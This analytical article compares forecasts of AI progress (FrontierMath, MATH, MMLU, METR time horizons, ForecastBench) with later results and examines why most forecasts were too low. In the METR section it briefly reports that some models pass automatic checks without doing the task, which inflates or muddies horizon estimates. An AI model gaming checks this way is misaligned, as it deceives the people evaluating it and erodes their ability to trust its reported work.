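Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI systems have even matched superforecasters. The human score comes from individuals who worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. Some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are close to dataset questions. The company also suspects that AI systems get much of their accuracy from market prices. In the institute's earlier work, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, so it was practically copying them.

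These objections matter more for whether AI can replace a team of superforecasters than for LEAP's question, which was about the fixed 2024 score. Copying a market price is a reasonable way to do well on the benchmark, although it depends on other people making their own forecasts. The age of the human score is a problem for both questions, because the difficulty adjustment becomes less reliable every month. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

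Good Judgment's own counterexample, a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions in which an AI system did about as well as the market, is weak evidence. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters' forecast was 100%, the market's was in the low 90s and the AI's was below 90% for a time. A forecast of 93% gets a Brier penalty of only 0.005 when the event happens, and one of 88% gets 0.014, so a single decision on which everyone was nearly certain is little evidence of who forecasts better. Metaculus's quarterly contests provide stronger evidence, because its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. The professionals have won every contest, by a large margin according to Good Judgment.

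If the parity result holds, Cowen's estimate of one or two years was about right and Silver's estimate of 10 to 15 years was far too long. All three LEAP medians would probably be too late as well, though the superforecasters' median would be the closest.

### Experts and superforecasters compared

The table shows which LEAP forecasts AI has already overtaken.

| Question | Median expert | Superforecasters | Outcome so far |
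|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | similar | Too low: 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | similar | Overtaken on corrected problems (87%), open on the original ones |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | similar | Overtaken on corrected problems (87%), open on the original ones |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | | Too low: at least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | 33% | top quarter at least 60% | Expert median reached about five years early |
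| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | Open, with rough parity in July 2026 |

In XPT, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI results. In LEAP, the two groups mostly agree, but Murphy and colleagues found that where they differed in the first three waves, experts tended to expect more progress. For ForecastBench, superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts. This may be because they know that kind of test unusually well, but they also gave an earlier date on LEAP's spring 2026 question about the length of software tasks that AI can complete.

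Superforecasters have also changed their minds more than experts have. In its first and eighth waves, nine months apart, LEAP asked participants to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is comparable to credit cards and level 8 to electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which closed more than half of the gap between the two groups.

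The two groups could also have converged because LEAP's experts are less immersed in AI than XPT's were. But LEAP's computer scientists and industry staff made much the same forecasts as its economists, so a panel of only AI specialists would probably not have expected much more progress. Expertise did little to keep the median expert from forecasting too low on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

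## Forecasts for 2026 of how long a task AI can complete

Several forecasters have predicted how long a software task AI will be able to complete by the end of 2026. They use METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. A model's 50% time horizon is the time human experts need for tasks that the model completes half the time. By November 2026 the best models had probably passed the first of these forecasts, but METR could no longer measure their horizons precisely.

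### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.
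2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a straight line in log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the drop in log-odds each time the task length doubles. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and b is 0.46. A one-hour task is three doublings shorter, so the log-odds of success are 3 × 0.46 = 1.38, which is equivalent to an 80% chance. The model's 80% horizon is therefore one hour. A 64-hour task is three doublings longer than eight hours, so the model's chance of success would be 20%.

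The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it, since AI is usually several times faster than people on tasks it can do. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours and might take an experienced colleague much less.

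### A score with no maximum

A time horizon can keep doubling, unlike a percentage score, and an error in the assumed pace grows with every doubling. Errors are therefore easier to compare as ratios. Forecasts of 10 and 50 hours are both one doubling too low if the results are 20 and 100 hours.

At the end of 2025, the longest published 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table extends that figure through the end of 2026 at three growth rates.

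| Doubling time | Doublings in 2026 | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 16 hours |
| 5 months | 2.4 | 25 hours |
| 4 months | 3.0 | 39 hours |

METR originally estimated that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every seven months over the long run. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimates of the recent pace rose sharply. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the change, put the new pace at about a tenfold increase a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. The analysis forecast that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

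*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports a similar revision at the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. From the same starting point, a doubling time of 5.5 months gives a task length of 22 hours at the end of 2026, and 4.5 months gives 31 hours.

Counting doublings assumes that each one is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that it fails for short tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to what METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though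 both are tenfold increases. The problem affects estimates of the past trend more than extrapolations that start from five hours.

### Cotra's forecast in January

On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who was working at METR by March, forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by 31 December. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. These nearly match the three results in the table, so she gave roughly a one in five chance that progress would be slower than the seven-month trend, and the same chance that it would be faster than a doubling every four months.

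In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised her median in case the recent speed-up was real. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure precisely, which she guessed would actually be around 40 hours.

In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, could complete tasks about 12 hours long. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean AI had barely improved since Opus 4.5, while the high end would mean it had already passed Cotra's 80th percentile for the end of the year. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, so the uncertainty in measuring an existing model was equivalent to more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

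### Why the measurements became so uncertain

METR didn't have enough hard tasks left. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails. With only a few, a lucky run or a faulty task can move the estimate by many hours.

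The lengths of those tasks are also uncertain. According to METR (2026), the set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more across all its subjects, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the other 26. Although the time horizon has no maximum in principle, METR added a warning in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Some models find ways to pass the automatic check without doing the task, and METR normally counts this as failure. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

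| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | |

METR didn't consider any of these measurements robust. The result is below Cotra's 20th percentile under the standard rule, but far above her 80th if the cheating attempts are left out.

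The pace of progress is more certain than any model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every model's true horizon is 2.3 times METR's figure, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same.

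Another version included the people who tried a task and failed, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's averages leave these people out, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. If METR also gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, it has underestimated the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, and the true doubling time is shorter. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

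### Cotra's revision in March

By early March, Cotra thought her January forecast was clearly too low. She no longer found it plausible that, after ten more months of progress, AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year on the kind of tasks METR uses, if anyone could measure it. Besides Opus 4.6's results, she cited AI agents that had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). These projects would have taken a person weeks or months, though they came with unusually precise instructions.

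She also had a theoretical reason to expect faster growth. A month-long project usually consists of parts that different people can do separately, whereas a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide because each step depends on the last. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, but many large software projects may be more like such a collection of short tasks than they look. If so, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of almost any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

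Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used time horizons to predict when AI would replace human programmers at AI companies. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they write that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will keep getting faster, and that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace these programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. By August, the three forecasters preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

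### What the LEAP panel expected

LEAP, the expert panel that also forecast FrontierMath scores, asked about METR's 80% horizon in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. This was already above the public's median and less than half an hour short of the other two medians. At a doubling every four months, AI would reach the experts' median in about two weeks.

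Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes 1.18 doublings, or about one every seven months over the roughly eight months between the survey and the end of the year. So the median expert was expecting about the pace of METR's original trend, three months after METR's revised figures had pointed to a much faster one. Starting from Mythos Preview's score, even a doubling every seven months would give 6.7 hours by the end of December, and a doubling every four months would give 12 hours.

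The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The experts' date is hard to reconcile with their forecast of 3.4 hours for 2026. Growing from 3.4 hours to eight by the end of 2030 would require only one doubling every 39 months, so progress would have to become more than five times slower after 2026. The two medians could come from different people, but even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours to eight by early 2027. Unlike MATH scores, which forecasters predicted in 2022, the horizon has no ceiling that would justify expecting a slowdown.

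### The 2026 AI Digest survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project also repeated their 2025 survey. The new questions cover benchmark scores, AI companies' revenues, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work (uplift). Respondents could skip any question.

The survey closed on 25 January, so everyone answered before METR measured Opus 4.6. That should make its forecasts easier to interpret than those of the 2025 survey, because OpenAI announced o3 halfway through that one. The AI Futures Project announced the new survey while it was still open, and the announcement did not include median forecasts. The questions run to the end of 2026. The revenue forecasts will be especially interesting because those in the 2025 survey were far too low.

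### METR's figures from November

On 20 November METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The measurements use many tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the old problem with long tasks remains.

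If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Cotra's January median was 0.74 doublings too low, which is less than three months of progress at the current pace. The result is at about her 80th percentile. Her March guess of more than 100 hours may turn out too high, because doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in late November gives only about 52 hours by the end of the year. She may have overreacted to one strong result, as some survey respondents did on FrontierMath after o3. But she was thinking of tasks like METR's old ones, and a more open-ended set should give shorter horizons.

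Models did much worse on tasks where a program can't check the answer. METR had them design new tests of AI for its own researchers to use, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. They made some progress at designing tests, where METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

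Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He estimates that the same models' horizons on METR's scale would be 33 and 41 times longer. METR hadn't measured the models directly, so he based those estimates on an index of other benchmarks, and critics have replied that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. His argument is a good reason not to treat a 40-hour horizon as a week of an employee's work, but it doesn't affect whether the forecasts were right, because they were about METR's measurements.

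This was the position in early December 2026:

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Value when forecast | Median | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra in January, 50% horizon | 4.8 hours | 24 hours | Probably too low, final figure open |
| Cotra in March, 50% horizon | 12 hours | more than 100 hours | Open |
| LEAP experts, 80% horizon | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | Open, 3.1 hours in May |
| LEAP superforecasters, 80% horizon | 1.5 hours | 3.5 hours | Open, 3.1 hours in May |
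| LEAP public, 80% horizon | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | Too low |
| Cotra, Epoch AI's capability index | 154 | 169 | Open |
| Cotra, revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | about $30 billion | $110 billion | Open |
| Cotra, share of Americans naming technology as the top issue | 1% | 2% | Open |

The LEAP medians for experts and superforecasters are probably also too low. In spring, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours was eight times the best 80% horizon. At the same ratio, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about five hours.

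Epoch AI's index combines 37 benchmarks into one number. Cotra forecast a score of 169 by adding a year of the recent trend to the starting score. A score of 169 corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath, though she expected a little less, perhaps 80%. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected FrontierMath problems.

### Ten forecasts without a scale

In January, Cotra also forecast whether AI would be able to do ten particular tasks by the end of the year. In each of five fields, she chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. If she was well calibrated, AI should manage around four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. She reviewed the forecasts on 13 August.

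| Field | Easier task (80%) | In August | Harder task (20%) | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Organising | Children's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film | Close | Festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
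| Making games | Simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Excellent visual novel or ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Paper fit for a top journal or conference | Unclear |

Some of these were clear successes. Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, and several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad. In the best published attempt Cotra found at the harder game, AI won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one.

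The unclear cases depend on what the forecast meant. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with computer-checked proofs, but several people doubted that it could explain the work well enough to write the paper by itself. Cotra had mostly been thinking of the mathematics and considered that AI had exceeded the forecast in spirit. AI also seemed to have every skill needed to organise the children's party, but she found no example of it doing so. Perhaps nobody had seriously tried, as with MATH before Minerva.

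Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. The number of tasks completed is weaker evidence by itself. By mid-August, 60% of the forecast period had passed, so steady progress towards four easier tasks and one harder one would have meant 2.4 easier tasks and 0.6 harder ones completed. The actual count was three, plus one if the mathematics paper is included. She had also picked tasks that were easy to describe precisely, which tends to favour AI. She relied heavily on two AI models, Fable and Sol, to check what AI had achieved, though when their assessments of the party differed, she used the more sceptical one.

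Her remaining January forecasts were about much more extreme events. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She gave 5% to an AI that beats the best human expert in every field, 2.5% to AI that could sustain itself if all humans died, and 0.5% to a permanent loss of control over AI.

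In November METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the report that the company had probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold requires AI to have doubled the pace of progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. A company can cross it while still depending on its researchers, so crossing it would not settle the 10% forecast, which stays open until 31 December.

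## How the errors compare and what explains them

Most of the forecasts were too low, but by very different amounts. The table compares 25 median forecasts of percentage scores on language benchmarks with the results. It leaves out RE-Bench and METR's time horizon, which aren't measured in percentages, and the Olympiad, for which people forecast a date. A plus sign means the result was above the forecast.

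The last column shows whether the result fell inside the forecasters' 90% credible interval. For the AI Digest survey, it shows the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result, and for LEAP, it shows whether the result fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| Forecasters and date | Benchmark and target date | Months ahead | Starting score | Median | Result | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds | Inside the interval? |
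|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, September 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 9 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 | No |
| | MATH, June 2023 | 21 | 6.9% | 21% | 69.6% | +48.6 | +2.15 | No |
| | MATH, June 2024 | 33 | 6.9% | 31% | 91.1% | +60.1 | +3.13 | No |
| | MATH, June 2025 | 45 | 6.9% | 52% | at least 98.2% | +46.2 | +3.92 | No |
| | MMLU, June 2022 | 9 | 44–54% | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 | No |
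| Hypermind, July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 11 | 50.3% | 64.1% | 69.6% | +5.5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | MMLU, June 2023 | 11 | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% | +13.9 | +0.88 | No |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 11 | 50.3% | 74% | 69.6% | −4.4 | −0.22 | Yes |
| | MATH, June 2024 | 23 | 50.3% | 83% | 91.1% | +8.1 | +0.74 | – |
| | MATH, June 2025 | 35 | 50.3% | 88% | at least 98.2% | +10.2 | +2.01 | – |
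| | MMLU, June 2023 | 11 | 67.5% | about 83% | 86.4% | +3.4 | +0.26 | Yes |
| | MMLU, June 2024 | 23 | 67.5% | 88% | at least 90.0% | +2.0 | +0.21 | – |
| | MMLU, June 2025 | 35 | 67.5% | 93% | at least 93.3% | +0.3 | +0.05 | – |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 11 | 50.3% | 73% | 69.6% | −3.4 | −0.17 | Yes |
| | MATH, June 2024 | 23 | 50.3% | 80.7% | 91.1% | +10.4 | +0.90 | Yes |
| | MMLU, June 2023 | 11 | 67.5% | 82% | 86.4% | +4.4 | +0.33 | Yes |
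| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | MATH, June 2024 | 20 | 50.3% | at most about 78% | 91.1% | at least +13 | at least +1.06 | Yes |
| XPT AI experts, October 2022 | MATH, June 2024 | 20 | 50.3% | 80% | 91.1% | +11.1 | +0.94 | Yes |
| AI Digest, before o3, December 2024 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 12 | 2.0% | about 11% | 40.7% | +30 | +1.7 | – |
| AI Digest, after o3, to January 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 12 | 24% | about 50% | 40.7% | −9 | −0.4 | – |
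| AI Digest, all respondents | Cybench, end of 2025 | 12 | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20.0 | +1.03 | 70% of intervals |
| | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 12 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 | 86% of intervals |
| | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 12 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 | 87% of intervals |
| LEAP experts, summer 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 5 | 19% | 31% | 40.7% | +9.7 | +0.42 | Yes |
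| LEAP experts, December 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 12 | 7% | 14% | at least 33% | at least +19 | at least +1.1 | – |

Hypermind's 2021 forecast interval for the best MATH score in 2025 had an upper end of about 60%. Since a record can't fall, the same forecasters must have thought a score above 60% at least as unlikely for 2023 and 2024. The starting score for MMLU in 2021 is a range because Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) lists 43.9% for GPT-3 as released and 53.9% for a version with extra training, which may not have been eligible.

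### Horizon, starting score and type of forecaster

Of the 25 median forecasts, 21 were too low. These forecasts cover only 13 results, and one strong model often set several of those results. The errors are therefore not independent, and they are much weaker evidence of bias than 21 heads in 25 coin tosses would be.

Longer-range forecasts had larger errors in log-odds, but only slightly larger ones in percentage points. The median miss was 0.44 in log-odds for forecasts a year ahead or less and about 1.0 for those of 20 months or more. In percentage points, it was 9.7 and 10.8. Most of the longer forecasts were about scores near the maximum, where a few points make a big difference in log-odds.

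The error in Hypermind's 2021 forecasts for MATH grew with time because the crowd underestimated the pace of improvement by roughly the same proportion throughout. In log-odds, it expected 26% of the gain that occurred by June 2022, 37% of the gain by 2023 and by 2024, and 41% of the gain by 2025. On MMLU, the error in Metaculus's 2022 forecasts shrank from 0.26 for 2023 to 0.05 for 2025, because the benchmark's faulty questions kept scores from rising much further. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no relation between forecast horizon and accuracy in a separate set of Metaculus questions about AI, though it mostly compared horizons of less than a year with horizons of about two years.

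The starting score mattered more. In forecasts made a year ahead or less, the average miss was 1.58 in log-odds when AI started below 10%, 0.61 when it started between 10% and 40%, and 0.39 when it started higher. The misses rank in the same order when measured in percentage points.

One reason may be that people judge progress in percentage points. Benjamin Todd, a member of the LEAP panel who writes about AI, reviewed his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026). He admits that he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds these are gains of 0.71 and 0.81, while going from 10% to 12% is a gain of only 0.20. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% may conclude that little has changed, even though the model now solves twice as many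 problems. But only three of the table's forecasts for a year or less started from scores below 10%, and all three were about mathematics or programming, so the subject may have mattered as much as the low score.

Types of forecaster can be compared fairly only when they answered the same question at about the same time. Hypermind's two July 2022 forecasts for June 2023 missed by an average of 0.57 in log-odds, compared with 0.24 for Metaculus's and 0.25 for Steinhardt's. In XPT, the experts' median forecast for MATH was at least two points closer to the result than the superforecasters'. Timing had a much larger effect. Hypermind's median forecast for the June 2023 MATH score was 21% before Minerva came out and 64.1% afterward, which cut the error from 48.6 points to 5.5. All six forecasts in the table whose 90% intervals missed the result were Hypermind's, but five of them were made before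 Minerva came out.

### A flat early trend

No single explanation fits every row. The largest errors came from new methods that arrived when AI could still solve very few of a benchmark's problems, which left forecasters little to extrapolate from. MATH is the clearest example. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and Planned Obsolescence took them to imply that good scores would take a while.

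Converting the scores to log-odds would not have helped forecasters in 2021. The record was 6.9% in March of that year and had not changed when Hypermind's contest closed in September. A straight line through those scores is flat on either scale and gives 6.9% for June 2022, a worse forecast than the crowd's 12.7%.

Extrapolating by model size does a little better. The larger GPT-2 had 15 times as many parameters as the smaller one and scored 6.9% instead of 5.4%, a gain of 0.26 in log-odds, or 0.22 for each tenfold increase in size. PaLM was 360 times larger again, which is about 2.6 tenfold increases:

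−2.60 + 2.56 × 0.22 = −2.03, or 11.6%.

This is close to both the crowd's forecast and PaLM's score of 8.8%. The early trend predicted the effect of size alone fairly well, but it contained no information about the effects of training on technical text or majority voting.

A forecaster could also have used the trend on another benchmark. The record on LAMBADA, the language test that Owain Evans mentioned, rose by 2.50 in log-odds within a year of the test's release. At that pace, the MATH score would have risen from 6.9% to 33% in nine months, and forecasting 33% would have cut the error by about half. But Evans chose LAMBADA after the MATH result was known, and a benchmark with slower progress would have helped less.

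After Minerva there were two different scores to draw a line through. Over the 15 months from March 2021 to June 2022, the record had risen by 2.61 in log-odds, or 2.09 a year. If t is the number of years after June 2022, the line is

log-odds = 0.01 + 2.09t.

For June 2023 this gives 2.10, or 89.1%. The table also shows a line at 60% of that pace, because Steinhardt guessed in July 2022 that progress would slow to that rate.

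| Date | Same pace | 60% of the pace | Metaculus, July 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 89.1% | 78.0% | 74% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 98.5% | 92.6% | 83% | 91.1% |
| June 2025 | 99.8% | 97.8% | 88% | at least 98.2% |

The full-pace line was about 20 points too high for 2023. By 2025 it was within two points, but with scores near the ceiling, almost any fast trend would have been that accurate. The slower line was 8 points too high in the first year and within two points in each of the next two years, much closer than Metaculus's later forecasts.

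Steinhardt had applied his 60% to percentage points. That worked better for 2023, giving 71%, and gives a good 92% for 2024, but an impossible 113% for 2025. Using log-odds avoids this, though a forecaster still has to guess the slowdown. The record rose at 64% of its early pace over the three years, so Steinhardt's guess of 60% was close. He could not have derived it from the two scores, and had based it on how other benchmarks had progressed.

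The MMLU error is evidence that flat trends don't explain the forecast errors in general. According to Steinhardt's figures, the record MMLU score had been rising for two years by July 2022, at 0.8 to 2.5 points a month depending on the period. Another year at those rates would have brought it to between 77% and 97.5%. Hypermind's forecast of 72.5% implied a rise of only 0.4 points a month, half the slowest of these rates.

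### Jumps and changes of pace

Minerva and o3 fit the idea that new methods move scores in jumps. Each scored several times the previous record when it was announced. The Metaculus forecast for MATH in 2023 and the AI Digest forecasts for FrontierMath, which came after these jumps, were somewhat too high, as one would expect if people mistake a jump for a new trend.

GPT-4's score on MMLU is a counterexample. It came mostly from general scaling, on a benchmark that had already been improving for years, but Hypermind's forecast was still 13.9 points too low. And on MATH, progress in log-odds got faster each year after Minerva.

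A lasting change in the pace of progress therefore better explains some of the later errors. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived on three of the four measures it examined. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index based on WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

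A one-time jump in scores and a lasting change of pace look the same at first, but they require different forecasts. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too low. Someone who assumed in 2022 that MATH scores would keep rising at Minerva's pace would have mistaken a jump for a change of pace and forecast scores that were too high.

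### Narrow intervals, old information and unfamiliarity with AI

The MMLU result fell outside the interval of Hypermind's 2021 forecast largely because the interval was too narrow. Prieto found a similar fault in forecasts that were too high. On those questions, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, four times as many results would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

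The AI Digest respondents' intervals were about the right width overall, but their median for Cybench was still 20 points too low. Interval width can't explain why so many more medians were too low than too high, because wider intervals would cover more misses in both directions.

Out-of-date information better explains the superforecasters' first XPT forecast for MATH, which most of them apparently made without knowing about Minerva. It doesn't explain Hypermind's 2021 forecast, because the 6.9% score those forecasters started from was current.

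An outdated starting figure often explains only part of a forecast's error. In the AI Digest question on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, respondents saw a starting value of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting value respondents saw. Applying the same growth to Epoch AI's figure gives $21.8 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

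Unfamiliarity with AI could explain some of the comparisons in XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave lower probabilities than the AI experts to all four AI outcomes. However, Good Judgment reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to win on ForecastBench two years earlier than the median expert did. The earlier date looks closer, given the rough parity that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026.

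A clearer counterexample is a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026. Evidently, people who know the field well can still make very large errors, though mathematicians might have done better or worse.

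### Are these questions a biased sample?

Researchers design benchmarks to be hard for current models, and people write forecasting questions about the ones that seem important. When models start to score well on a hard benchmark, the forecasts that failed to predict it become famous. A critic could therefore argue that this record makes forecasters look worse than they are.

Forecasters know when a test is hard and can take into account how quickly scores rose on earlier hard tests, so choosing hard tests doesn't by itself make forecasts too low. Bias arises when people decide which forecasts to discuss after seeing the results. This is a danger with single examples such as MATH, so it helps to look at whole sets of questions that organisers fixed in advance.

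Results were above the median forecast on three of the four benchmarks in Hypermind's 2021 contest. All four AI results in the XPT summary were higher than expected. In the AI Digest survey, two medians were clearly too low, one was too high, and those for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Underprediction is more common than overprediction in these sets, but by less than a list of famous misses would suggest. The sets consist mostly of benchmarks, so they can't show whether people underestimate AI in general.

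A record score can show that a forecast was too low before its target date, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until that date arrives. A review of open forecasts will therefore find the low ones first. The LiveCodeBench Pro row is in the table for this reason. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, whereas a forecast of 80% for the end of 2026 would still be open.

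### Questions on which people expected too much

The AI questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 are a useful check because they covered much more than benchmarks. There were 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto, who analysed them for the foundation, looked at which percentile of the community's final forecast each result fell in. If forecasters tend to guess neither too high nor too low, results should be spread evenly across the percentiles, and over the whole set they were.

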